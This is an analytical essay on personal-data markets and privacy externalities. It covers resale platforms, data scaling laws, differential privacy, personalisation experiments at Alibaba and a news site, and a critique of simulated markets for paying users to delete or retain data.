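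The mediator also needs to know the correlations, and people who want privacy have to trust it with their records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends restricting inference directly, for instance by forbidding companies to use one person's data to draw conclusions about others. It also suggests differential privacy, but this guarantees Mara very little if many people resemble her. With 1,000 such people and an ε of 0.01 for each, the combined ε is 10.

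### When other people's data helps

The platform in *Too Much Data* uses what it learns in ways that users dislike or are indifferent to. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, let consumers learn from the data as well. An intermediary buys information from consumers about what they want and sells it to a firm that sets prices. Consumers see the pooled data too, which helps them judge, for example, whether a new gadget is worth buying. Other people's sales change a consumer's payoff by

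½ × (G_all − G_own) − ⅜ × G_others,

where each G is the share of the variation in her willingness to pay that a set of data explains: everyone's data, her own, or everyone's except hers. The first term is her benefit from knowing better what she wants. The second is her loss when the firm uses other people's data to set her price.

In a large market where everyone has the same tastes, G_all and G_others are both close to 1. Other people's data then helps her only if her own information explains less than a quarter of the variation. She gains 0.075 if it explains 10 per cent and loses 0.325 if it explains 90 per cent.

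The intermediary makes a profit only if other people's data explains at least a third of what everyone's data explains together, because it can then buy each person's data cheaply. It may therefore trade data that harms consumers and ignore data that would help them. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of patients who need a treatment to different degrees but misjudge its risks in the same way. Pooling their data would correct the shared error, but one patient's data doesn't predict what another needs, so the intermediary would have to pay too much for the data.

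They also find that the intermediary earns more if it collects data anonymously. The firm can then set only a market-wide price, but the intermediary saves more in compensation than it loses in revenue. As the number of consumers grows, the payment to each falls toward zero and the total payment stays below a fixed limit, while revenue keeps growing. If the intermediary instead has to win consumers over one at a time, without relying on their expectations about others, the total payment grows only logarithmically with the number of consumers.

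Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, shows that one person's disclosure can harm some similar customers and help others. In Sun's example, each customer values an insurance policy at either 3 or 1. The insurer charges a customer 3 if it believes the chance that she values the policy at 3 is more than one third, and 1 otherwise. Someone else's data can therefore triple her price by raising the insurer's estimate of that chance from 30 to 35 per cent, or cut her price from 3 to 1 by lowering the estimate from 35 to 30 per cent. The effect disappears under perfect competition, because prices then don't depend on what insurers believe about her. Sun finds that letting each customer decide whether a company may use another person's record to set her price works better than either a ban or no regulation.

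### Platforms that resell data

Data often passes through several companies. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) models a user who gives data to platforms in return for their services, and a buyer, such as an advertiser, who buys that data from the platforms. Each platform first decides whether to operate and how much noise to add to the data it resells. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer decides what to buy. The user gains 0.5 from each service and loses λ for each unit of information that reaches the buyer, who values each unit at V.

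A platform earns more from cleaner data, so it reduces the noise until the user is barely willing to share. At that point, her privacy loss cancels the whole benefit of the service. This table applies the model to a user with a λ of 3.

| Platforms | Benefit to user from services | User's privacy loss | Revenue per platform from resale | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 × V | 0 |
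| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.133 × V | 0.067 × V |

Competition between the platforms helps the buyer because their data overlaps, so each can charge only for what its data adds to the other's. The user gets a second service but loses an equal amount of privacy.

If the buyer values data highly, more platforms can cover their costs. A platform earns 0.5 from providing its service, so one with costs of 0.55 has to sell data as well. With two platforms and a λ of 3, such a platform enters once V reaches 0.375. Total welfare rises with the number of platforms, but the user's payoff stays at zero. Her payoff stays there only if the platforms know her λ. If they had to choose one noise level for many different users, those who cared less about privacy would gain.

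A ban on resale is best for the user if every platform can stay in business without resale revenue. If one platform has costs of 0.55, a ban drives it out of the market and leaves her with 0.5 from the other. Fallah and colleagues show that she can do better if the regulator bans resale only for platforms that don't need the revenue and requires the others to add a minimum amount of noise. If V is 0.9, noise that lets the high-cost platform just cover its costs would give her 0.83. The regulator would have to know the platforms' costs accurately.

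*Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) studies a seller that doesn't know how much each customer would pay for its product. Revenue from reselling customers' data lets the seller cut the price by enough to keep its most reluctant buyer. If the customers who value the product most also mind data use least, the discount more than compensates them, and a ban on resale would hurt them. If they mind it most, the discount is too small to compensate them. When companies can make binding privacy promises, the seller can offer a cheaper version with resale and a more expensive one without it. Neither a ban nor unrestricted resale is better for everyone involved than offering both versions.

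### Weighing better accuracy against leaked information

One more record from Mara can affect other people in two ways. It may improve a model they use, which is worth G to them in total, and it may reveal information about them, which costs them H. Her sale raises welfare if

value to the service + her own accuracy gain + G − H > her own privacy loss.

Neither she nor the service takes G or H into account. If the service pays her exactly what the record is worth to it, people sell too little data when G is larger and too much when H is larger. Offering everyone the same price reduces supply further, as it did with discounts for data.

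When nobody pays for data, a shortage is much more likely than a surplus. In the earlier withdrawal game, 1,000 users left 1,000 records in the model when the best total was 1,000,000. If each record also caused other people as much privacy loss as it caused its owner, the best total would fall to 500,000. The loss to others would have to be 999 times the owner's loss before 1,000 records was the right amount. A surplus is mainly a risk when a service offers something in return for data.

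G and H both shrink as more people sell, but at different rates. In the next example, the accuracy gained from the first sale is worth €20 to other people, from the second €10, from the third €6.67 and so on, following a logarithmic accuracy curve. Those who refuse to sell would lose €1,000 in total if the service knew everything about them, and all correlations are 0.5.

| Sale | Accuracy gain to others, G | Harm to others from leaks, H | Total gain so far | Total harm so far |
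|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | €20.00 | €125.00 | €20 | €125 |
| 10th | €2.00 | €9.62 | €59 | €385 |
| 100th | €0.20 | €0.14 | €104 | €485 |
| 1,000th | €0.02 | less than €0.01 | €150 | €499 |

From the 70th sale onwards, each new sale does other people more good than harm, so a subsidy for the 100th seller would seem justified. But the first 100 sales together have left other people €381 worse off, so it would have been better never to open the market unless the sellers and the service gained more than that. Comparing G and H for the next record can show whether to add data to an existing market, but not whether the market should exist.

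Accuracy is likely to matter more than leaks about other people when the data goes into a traffic forecast for a whole city, since the forecast helps everyone and doesn't require conclusions about any individual. If a company uses the data to set individual insurance prices, the leaks are likely to matter more, especially if the people with most to lose resemble those who sell willingly.

### Why a low price reveals little about privacy

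Acemoglu and colleagues note that economists have treated people's willingness to share data for little or nothing as evidence that they don't value privacy much. The first table shows why this inference is weak. A person who sells for 11 cents may have either a λ of €10 and data that closely resembles that of 99 other sellers, or a λ of 22 cents and data unrelated to anyone else's. She would pay up to €9.00 to prevent all 100 sales in the first case, and 11 cents to prevent her own in the second.

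For the same reason, we can't tell how much people care about privacy from the low prices they accept for their data in some experiments. Asking people what they would pay to stop a company collecting everyone's data would tell us more than asking each person what price she would accept for her own.

People may also care about harming others, a motive these models leave out. In a large online experiment, *Keep them out of It!* found that participants were less willing to sell data when the sale could compromise other people's privacy and expose them to personalised prices. The researchers suggested that consent forms could warn users of such effects, according to King's College London's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others privacy*.

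### Individual predictions and general patterns

The platform in *Too Much Data* estimates something about each named person, but a trained model may learn only general patterns. A traffic model can learn that trains are full at eight in the morning without learning anything about Mara. To predict something personal about her, the operator usually also needs facts about her, such as her age and address. If the operator never collects those facts or never makes the prediction, the leak may do her no harm.

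General patterns can still hurt her. In the model Bergemann and colleagues use, a firm with only anonymous data raises its price for everyone when it learns that demand is high. People disagree about whether this is a loss of privacy or just a higher price. It counts as a loss in the models either way, so their welfare results partly depend on that choice.

*Too Much Data* also leaves out the main benefit of a shared model, which is a service that improves for everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues say their results would still hold if users received part of the gain from the platform's knowledge of them, but that gain comes from better predictions about each user. Their analysis therefore has no counterpart to G in the comparison above.

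The size of H depends on correlations that these papers assume rather than measure. The 2019 version cites Cambridge Analytica, which used data from 270,000 Facebook users to infer information about more than 50 million people. But the app that collected the data had access to those users' news feeds and messages, which contain other people's words. The case therefore at least partly involves direct disclosure, and it provides no estimate of how well one person's data predicts a stranger's. The three-layer model has only one user, so it can't represent leaks between users. Fallah and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

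## Measurements of how accuracy depends on the amount of data

The exponential accuracy curve behind many of the earlier examples comes from one set of experiments by Cui and Cheung. They trained small neural networks on three standard datasets: MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Adult Income (census records). They removed a random part of the data, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, rebuilt the model without it and measured accuracy on held-out test data. They did this both by retraining from scratch and with shards.

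Under both methods, accuracy fell slowly at first and faster as more data was deleted, and an exponential curve fitted the results well. Retraining time fell linearly with the amount of data deleted, because every new model made the same number of passes over the remaining data. Sharding saved little work, since deleting even 1 per cent of the data at random affects almost every shard. The first deletion in a batch therefore triggers a nearly complete retraining, and each further deletion slightly shortens it.

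This design makes it hard to draw conclusions about large models. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the networks had at most four layers. Their size did not change with the amount of data, whereas developers of large models choose a size to suit the data. Removing all the data also left the networks nothing to learn from, but a company that lost all its users' data could still train a language model on public text.

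### The power law for language models

Developers usually judge a language model by its *prediction error* (they call it "loss"), which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trace the standard formula for this error to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, which Hoffmann and colleagues refined in 2022. With some letters changed, it is

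error = e + a / N^α + b / D^β.

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of *tokens* in the training data, each of which is a word or part of one. The first term, e, is the error that would remain with unlimited data and a model of unlimited size, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the error added by having too small a model, and the third is the error added by having too little data. Researchers estimate the constants from many small training runs and use them to forecast the error of larger ones.

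The third term is a *power law*: multiplying the data by a given factor always divides the term by the same amount. If β is 0.3, a value assumed here for illustration, halving the data raises the term by 23 per cent, and cutting the term in half takes ten times as much data. (Other figures without a source in this section are also fresh calculations.)

The next table compares this power law with the exponential curve that Han and colleagues use in their simulations. Each figure is the damage from removing some of the data, as a percentage of the damage from removing 90 per cent of it.

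| Data removed | Exponential curve | Power law, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 34 | 23 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 124 | 300 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for small withdrawals, but it matters a great deal when almost everybody withdraws, because the power law keeps getting steeper. Cui and Cheung took no measurements for withdrawals between 90 and 100 per cent, so their experiments can't show which curve is right in that range.

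### Repeating data and rewriting it

The standard formula assumes that a model is trained on each token once. A company that is short of data can train on the same data several times, and each complete pass is called an *epoch*. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how well this works on models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. They compared each run on repeated data with runs of the same model on fresh data.

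A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, and tokens in later epochs were worth less. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs when the model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it had 300. If the average is one half at five epochs, the four repeats are worth two fresh datasets, so the company gets as much from its data as from three times the amount used once.

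Repeating data makes withdrawals less harmful than a one-pass curve suggests. Suppose a company planned a single pass over its training data, but half of the data, chosen at random, disappears. The company can make two passes over the remaining half with the same amount of computation, and this is worth 94 to 101 per cent of the original data. A company that already repeats its data heavily can make up less of the loss this way.

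Too much repetition can make a model worse. In about a quarter of the runs where Chai and Xiong could compare repeated training with a single pass over the same data, the repeated training gave the worse model. Lovelace and colleagues explain this with an extra term for overfitting, which occurs when a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of general patterns. The term grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the data. They tested the resulting advice with 500 million different tokens and a fixed amount of computing. A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes over the data reached a perplexity (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten passes. So even a company with plenty of computing power can't make up for missing data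 indefinitely by repeating what it has.

Companies can also have one model write training data for another. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) trains a 300-million-parameter model on real documents and several rewrites of each, which another model wrote as encyclopedia articles. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares natural web text, purely synthetic text, and mixtures that are one-third or two-thirds synthetic. In that paper too, a model generated the synthetic text from real web documents.

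Rewriting therefore produces more training text from people's data, but it still needs that data. It can give a model more ways of saying something, but Mara's operator can't learn from it which trains were full last Tuesday. Rewriting also makes data harder to withdraw, because a rewritten message may still contain what its author wanted removed.

### Accuracy under differential privacy

With more contributors, each person has less influence on a privately trained model, so less noise is enough to hide that influence. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this helps. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise and with no noise.

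The table gives the estimated prediction error when each person contributes one 512-token passage and extra computing would no longer help much.

| Contributors | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

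Ten times as many contributors make up for roughly a sixteenfold cut in ε. For example, 10 million people at ε = 64 and 100 million at ε = 4 both give an error of 1.66. For a simple average, ten times as many people allow only a tenfold cut, which leaves the total payment for privacy unchanged. The sixteenfold cut would reduce the total by three-eighths if each person's privacy loss were λ × ε, but that is doubtful at such high values of ε.

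Paying 100 million people for ε = 1 would still cost €5 billion at λ = €50, for a model with 130 million parameters. A budget of €10 million would be enough only if the average λ were 10 cents. With 10 million people and ε = 1, increasing computation beyond about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations brings hardly any improvement.

Many of these figures are forecasts. McKenna and colleagues processed 1,024 examples at a time and calculated what would happen with the far larger batches that private training needs. Their own checks suggest this shortcut isn't entirely accurate.

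In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) have since used a modified version of the approach to plan the training of a larger model, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, and predicted its final error to within 1 per cent. The model has an ε of at most 2, under a looser definition of differential privacy. When the researchers prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training passages, they found no sign that it had memorised the rest, whereas earlier Gemma models had memorised some. But it answered 52 per cent of questions on an easy school science test correctly, compared with 71 per cent for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues put its overall performance at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier.

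Its guarantee also applies to each 1,024-token passage rather than to each person, so someone with 100 such passages in the training data has a combined ε of up to 200.

### Switching off personal data in a working service

All these experiments measure how changing the total amount of data affects a shared model. A service can also use Mara's own records to tailor what it shows her, and two field experiments measured the value of doing so.

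*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Tianshu Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on 555,800 customers of the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose the products on its home page for a random group of these customers. The algorithm was the same for the treated and control groups, but for the treated group it couldn't use a customer's age, sex, past clicks or purchases. It could still use data on which products were popular.

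*How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that customers clicked on 1.1 per cent of the products they saw, compared with 4.5 per cent in the control group. Average sales through home-page recommendations fell 81 per cent, from 1.363 to 0.257 per customer. The Chinese business school CKGSB (2024) reports that the number of different products recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90 per cent of their sales through home-page recommendations, while leading sellers lost 79 per cent. USC Marshall (2023), the business school of the University of Southern California, reports the largest declines among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns.

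The loss to the whole platform was much smaller, because treated customers searched more. By typing in what they wanted, they in effect supplied new data to replace the old. Yuan and colleagues find that extra sales through search made up for 53 per cent of the lost home-page sales. They also report that purchases through search rose by 6.4 per cent. If that figure refers to the value of purchases, ordinary search sales were about 9.1 per customer, and combined sales from search and recommendations fell by only about 5 per cent.

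The test lasted only one day, so its result may misstate the harm of a permanent ban. The harm could be smaller because the company would have time to build a better algorithm that didn't need personal data, or larger because customers who kept seeing irrelevant products might leave.

The second experiment, reported in *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021), ran for more than 20 weeks on a large German news site. It compared an editor's choice for the fourth article on the home page with an algorithm's. Readers saw one or the other at random on each visit, so the researchers could compare the same person's behaviour under both. A later version of the paper (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) appeared in *Management Science*.

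The algorithm increased clicks on that article by about 4 per cent on average, but the effect depended on how much data it had on the reader. The editor got more clicks from people with up to three previous visits. The algorithm overtook the editor at around five visits, and at 50 it got 18.5 per cent more clicks. Visits beyond 50 added little, so a reader with 1,000 recorded visits could probably delete most of them without noticing much difference.

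But she would need to keep the recent ones. In the first six days of January 2018, a programming error stopped the algorithm from receiving new personal data, and its recommendations drew about 11 per cent fewer clicks than the editor's. The loss was smaller for readers with a longer history. For a news site, a steady supply of new records is worth more than a large store of old ones, so a single payment for someone's past data would buy records that quickly become less useful.

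### Losing your own data and losing other people's

In the Alibaba experiment, the algorithm stopped using treated customers' own data but kept almost everyone else's. It could still recommend popular products because it had data on what millions of other people bought. It would have lost that information too if all of them had withdrawn their data. The 81 per cent fall therefore measures the value of personalisation, not how a shared model's accuracy depends on the amount of data.

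Claussen and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of other people's data. They compared days after heavy traffic with days after light traffic for readers about whom the algorithm had little data. More data from other readers improved recommendations for people with typical tastes but made essentially no difference for people with unusual ones.

When a user's data mainly improves her own recommendations, she gets most of the benefit, and that benefit doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. She therefore has a good reason to share some data without payment, at least until more data does little to improve her recommendations. Models of free-riding assume instead that her data improves a service everyone shares, so her own benefit from it is tiny. A service needs to pay mostly for data that benefits other users.

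### What one person's data is worth to a shared model

The power law also gives the value of one person's contribution. If her records are a small share s of the total, removing them raises the data term of the error by a fraction β × s. For example, if a user has written a million tokens, roughly the length of several novels, and the model trains on 13 trillion, the size of VaultGemma's dataset, then at β = 0.3 her withdrawal would raise the term by about one part in 43 million, which is too small a change for any test to detect.

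A tiny effect can still be worth money to a large service. Suppose Mara's operator has a million customers with similar amounts of data, and bad forecasts due to the remaining data term cost it €10 million a year. With β = 0.3, losing one customer's data would cost it another €3 a year.

If all the customers withdrew together, the operator would lose far more. Suppose it also has public data equal to the records of 1,000 customers. With only that data, bad forecasts would cost it €79 million a year, so its customers' data saves it €69 million a year, or €69 per customer. If the operator paid by Shapley value, as Liu's broker does, each customer would receive this €69. But if Mara bargains alone, the operator has no reason to pay her more than the €3 it loses when she leaves. To get more, customers would have to bargain as a group that could credibly threaten to withdraw all their data.

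Mara's contribution of €3 is the most the operator can gain from buying her data, and her privacy loss is the least she will accept for it. If her privacy loss is €1, a sale makes sense, and the payment rule determines who gets the remaining €2. If it is €5, she will refuse a payment based on her contribution. She would accept full compensation for her privacy loss, but the operator would then lose €2, which is worthwhile only if her data benefits other people by at least €2.

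The contribution rule becomes harsher when records differ in quality. In *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025) simulated a buyer trying to predict which Yelp reviews readers will find helpful. The buyer could reach its accuracy target with as little as 10 per cent of the reviews when it chose them by Shapley value, but needed nearly all of them when it chose at random.

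A buyer that paid only for useful reviews could therefore pay nine out of ten contributors nothing. But it has to examine everyone's data to find the useful reviews, so people lose privacy before they know whether they will earn anything. Mesana and colleagues propose a minimum payment for every member of a data union, an organisation that bargains for contributors. A fee for being assessed would also be consistent with paying people for the use of their data, because the assessment is itself a use.

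### When unusual records are worth more

The calculation of €3 assumes that all records are alike. Another record of the morning commute adds almost nothing to a model that already has a million of them, but the model may have only a handful from a night bus or a mountain village. Suppose 100 customers share their data on one railway line and 100,000 on another, and the error on each line follows its own power law with β = 0.3. One more customer's data then reduces the error for each person on the small line about 8,000 times as much as on the large one. Only a thousandth as many people benefit, so the data of an additional customer on the small line is worth about eight times as much in total.

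The full factor of 8,000 applies if everyone benefits from the rare record, as with the readings that a few phones produce just before a fault cuts off the whole city. Unusual data is worth far more than average data when the model has few similar examples and the situation it describes matters to many people or matters enormously to a few. Rare records can also make the model worse, as when a phone reports its location wrongly.

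An operator that measures only overall accuracy may still ignore the small line, since 100 customers barely affect the average. In the news experiment, readers with unusual tastes got the worst recommendations at first, but sharing their own data improved their recommendations more than it did for typical readers, so they have the most to gain from sharing. If they withhold their data, other people's data is unlikely to replace it, and a second pass over the remaining records won't recover what is lost.

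Differential privacy works against people with rare data, because it limits how much any one record can change the model, and a rare record is valuable only if it changes the model a lot. VaultGemma's results are consistent with this. Compared with the ordinary Gemma model, it did worst on a trivia quiz that depends on remembering particular facts, answering 11 per cent correctly against Gemma's 40. The two models also differ in other aspects of their training, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. But a company that promises each person a very small ε can't expect to learn much from something that appears in only one person's data, and it would have little reason to pay that person extra for it.

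## Simulated markets for deleting and keeping data

An accuracy curve shows what a service loses when users delete their data. By adding the cost of retraining and the users' privacy losses, researchers have simulated markets in which a price determines how much data stays in a model. Cui and Cheung's 2024 design makes users pay to delete records, while the one that Han and colleagues simulate pays them to leave records in place. (Figures without a source are again fresh calculations.)

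### Charging users for deletion

In the game that Cui and Cheung set up, the service first announces a price, b, for deleting one record. Each user then chooses how many of her d records to delete. Deleting x records gives her privacy worth λ ln(x + 1) and costs her b × x, so her best choice is

x = λ/b − 1.

She deletes nothing if this is negative and everything if it exceeds d. A user with ten records and a λ of 15 deletes four at a price of 3. She deletes all ten if the price is 1.36 or less, and none if it is 15 or more.

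The service anticipates these responses and chooses b to maximise its profit,

b × X − α × A(X) − β × T(X).

X is the number of records that all users delete, A(X) is the accuracy loss and T(X) is the retraining time. The weights α and β convert A and T into money. T is zero if nobody deletes a record, jumps at the first deletion and then falls slowly as X grows. A higher price brings in more money per deleted record but leads to fewer deletions, so an algorithm adjusts the price in small steps until profit stops rising.

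In the simulation, 6,000 users have each supplied ten images, but only some know they can delete their data. Cui and Cheung vary this share from none to all. They compare the charge with a ban on deletion and with free deletion, where every user who knows about deletion deletes everything. The charge gives the highest profit and the highest welfare. Free deletion causes heavy losses for the service, and welfare suffers once more than about 30 per cent of users know they can delete. Under the charge, profit rises with the share of users who know, because more of them pay.

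These users supply data but don't use the model, so a less accurate model doesn't harm them. Even those who barely care about privacy therefore delete all their data when deletion is free, which makes free deletion look as bad as possible.

### Who gains when the payment changes direction

At the same price per record, Mara deletes the same amount whether she pays to delete records or is paid to keep them in. But a service that maximises profit would set a different price in each case. Suppose each user has ten records, λ is spread evenly from 0 to 30, and each deletion costs the service 4. The figures below are averages per user, measured against a ban on deletion.

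| Arrangement | Records deleted | Service's payoff | User's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free deletion | 10 | −40.0 | 36.0 | −4.0 |
| Users pay 8.81 per deleted record | 0.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Service pays 2 per retained record | 6.0 | −32.0 | 40.0 | 8.0 |

Welfare would be highest, at 11.6, if the price equalled the service's cost of 4 and users deleted 2.8 records each. A service that sells deletions charges more than they cost it, so users delete too little. One that buys retained data pays less than the data is worth to it, so users delete too much. In this example, the loss of welfare is almost the same in both cases, but users are ten times better off when the service pays.

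The case for charging for deletion also depends on deletions being expensive. If each deletion cost the service only 1, welfare would be 26.0 per user with free deletion and 19.7 with the most profitable charge.

Cui and Cheung call current privacy law unfair to the service because the service bears the cost of unlearning. However, European users can already delete their data for free in ordinary cases, so none of them would pay 8.81 to do it. The charge would work only if the law removed that right, which would cut the average user's payoff from 36.0 to 4.0. Paying users to let the service keep their data would leave the right intact. Users would accept the payment only if they preferred it to deleting for free, and in the example both sides gain. Comparing total welfare can't show who should pay, because payments between users and the service cancel out in the total.

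Cui and Cheung reversed the payment in a longer 2025 version of their work, *Incentive Mechanism Design for Machine Unlearning*. In an academic CV, Cui describes the mechanism as compensation for data that users do not delete. These users also care about accuracy, and if they keep adjusting their choices in response to each other, they reach the game's only equilibrium. The service offers each user a personal price based on her privacy and accuracy sensitivities. To set that price, it has to know how much she values her privacy, which a private person might not want to reveal.

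### Raising the price round by round

Han and colleagues proposed a procedure in 2025 that avoids the need for this information. The service offers everyone the same price and raises it in rounds:

1. The service calculates how much more data it wants at the current price. It wants another record if keeping it saves more in accuracy than the price plus the extra retraining time.
2. It announces the price, and each user replies with the amount she will sell. Users know neither how much the service wants nor what others have sold.
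3. The service buys everything on offer, unless that is more than it wants. In that case it buys only what it wants and divides the purchase among the sellers.
4. It raises the price and starts again, stopping when it wants no more data.

The table follows this procedure for ten users with 6,000 records and a λ of 15 each, using the cost settings from the simulations. Users here ignore accuracy.

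| Price | Total the service wants to keep | Total users are willing to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 60,000 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.004 | 60,000 | 22,500 |
| 0.005 | 58,300 | 30,000 |
| 0.006 | 53,100 | 35,000 |
| 0.007 | 48,700 | 38,600 |
| 0.008 | 44,800 | 41,300 |
| 0.009 | 41,400 | 43,300 |

After the round at 0.008, the service has 41,300 records. At 0.009 it wants only about 100 more, while users offer another 2,100, so it has to ration its purchases. Han and colleagues test four ways of doing this: buying from the largest sellers first, from the smallest first, in random order, or from everyone in proportion to their offers. Average welfare ranges from 1,818 to 1,842 and is slightly higher under the smallest-first rule than under the others. The choice of rule matters little because rationing happens only in the last round.

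The procedure works well here because the final price roughly equals both what another record would save the service and the privacy loss to a user from selling it, so hardly any worthwhile sales remain. The service can reach this price without knowing anyone's λ. It also has little reason to keep the price low, because a higher price in one round doesn't increase what it pays for records it has already bought.

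### Why informed users would wait

Selling in every round is a bad deal for users. Mara, with a λ of 15, sells 1,001 records at 0.003, another 1,250 at 0.004, and so on, for a total of 4,126 by the round at 0.008. She receives 19.4 and loses privacy worth 17.4. If she had waited and sold the same records at 0.008, she would have received 33.0, for a net gain of 15.6 instead of 1.9.

Han and colleagues prove a version of this point in *The Price of Ignorance*. A user's privacy and the model's accuracy depend on how much data she sells in total, whereas her income also depends on when she sells it. If she sells in two rounds, she can earn more by moving the earlier sale to the later one. A user who knows how the market will develop therefore sells in a single round. The proof assumes that the last round is fixed and that the service buys whatever she offers.

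Uninformed users don't know when the service will stop, so they may lose the sale by waiting. Han and colleagues argue that these users will start selling as soon as it is profitable and continue in every later round. But Mara gains only 0.27 by selling at 0.003, and would gain 1.00 more by waiting to sell the same records at 0.004. She should sell early only if she thinks there is at least a 79 per cent chance that 0.003 is the last price. Gradual selling is therefore better understood as an assumption that users don't think ahead.

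How the money is divided depends heavily on whether users wait. In the example, the ten users together receive 136 less by selling gradually than by all waiting for 0.008. The service keeps the difference, and welfare stays the same. In the 2025 simulations, the procedure also left the service better off and users worse off than a single price did.

Han and colleagues say users have no reason to hold out together for a higher price, because withholding data would make the model less accurate for all of them. But at their settings, the ten users would lose only about 14 in total from lower accuracy if they withheld everything, and they could gain 136 from the higher price.

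### Is the price of ignorance near zero?

The main simulation in *The Price of Ignorance* repeats the market 5,000 times with ten randomly drawn users who care about accuracy. It compares three arrangements when all users know they can delete their data:

| Arrangement | What participants know | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised prices | The service knows every user's preferences | 1,968 |
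| Rising price, informed users | Users know about each other and plan ahead | 1,981 |
| Rising price, uninformed users | Each user knows only her own preferences | 1,977 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the service loses almost nothing by having no information about its users. They also test the effect of errors in the service's estimates of λ and θ. With no errors, personalised prices score 1,973 in this test and the uninformed procedure scores 1,981. When the typical error is five times the true value, the score for personalised prices falls to 1,821. The uninformed procedure is unaffected because it doesn't use the estimates.

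The first problem is that personalised prices score lowest of the three arrangements, although they are supposed to be the best possible. The same happens when users ignore accuracy, with scores of 1,976, 1,987 and 1,988. The true optimum can't score lower than another arrangement the service could have chosen. The differences are small enough that chance may explain them, or the program may not have found the best prices. Either way, Han and colleagues measured the procedure against a benchmark that isn't the maximum.

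The noise test also shows that prices matter little in this market. With an error five times the true value, more than 40 per cent of the estimates of λ are negative, but personalised prices lose only 8 per cent of their welfare. By the published formulas, doubling the procedure's final price would lower welfare by about 2 per cent, and halving it by about 5 per cent. Since nearly every reasonable price gives a similar result, information about users can't be worth much. The scores also include the privacy users would enjoy if they deleted everything for free, which accounts for about 1,330 of the 1,977.

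The procedure scores much better than a single price for everyone, which scores only about 1,520, but that price may have been designed for charging users to delete data rather than paying them to keep it. The formulas give a score of about 1,580 if the service uses the most profitable deletion charge, as in Cui and Cheung's 2024 game, and about 1,960 if it uses the most profitable single payment for retained data.

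Accuracy hardly affects users' choices in the test. Even the user who cares most about it values the gain from one more record at no more than 0.00012, while the price rises by 0.001 per round. The ten users' combined loss from an imperfect model is about 4 out of a total of nearly 2,000. Users supply between 73 and 75 per cent of their data at every level of accuracy sensitivity (θ). Because θ is too small to influence anyone's choice, these shares would be almost equal even without the effect that Han and colleagues suggest, in which payment evens out the shares by offsetting the temptation to free-ride.

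### An unproven equilibrium and an impossible accuracy loss

Han and colleagues claim that informed users have only one equilibrium. In their game, users sell one after another in different rounds, and a tie between two users has zero probability. This conflicts with the reason for selling only once, because if later prices are higher, every informed user wants to wait for the same last round.

The proof starts with the last seller and works backwards. Her payoff is concave, meaning it curves downwards and so has a single peak. The second-to-last seller has to consider how her sale changes what the last seller does. Han and colleagues state that her payoff is still concave when she does this, but they don't show it. The last seller's response could bend the payoff enough to create a second peak. The proof therefore doesn't establish that there is only one equilibrium, though there may well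 be.

They also report that the three arrangements remain close with 50 users, and that the procedure still finishes quickly with 100. These tests add 6,000 records per user without adjusting the exponential accuracy curve. With 100 users, deleting everything would cause an accuracy loss of about 48 million, where 1 means losing all accuracy. The tests therefore provide no evidence about larger markets.

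### When the service wants less data

In the main simulation, users sell less data than the service would keep if data were free. Han and colleagues also simulate a market in which users offer more than the service wants. They make accuracy more valuable and retraining about 175 times as expensive, so the service would keep only about 80 per cent of the data. Personalised prices score 7,581 and informed users 7,619, but the uninformed procedure scores 4,604, or 61 per cent of the personalised-price score. On these figures, the claim that ignorance does almost no harm holds only when supply is short.

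The paper attributes the gap of 2,977 to rationing, which leads to buying data from the wrong users. But rationing affects only whose privacy is lost, and all the users' privacy together is worth about 1,330, so it can't explain a gap this large. The gap is very close to 3,000, the simulated cost of retraining on all 60,000 records. The program may have counted this cost for one arrangement and not for the others.

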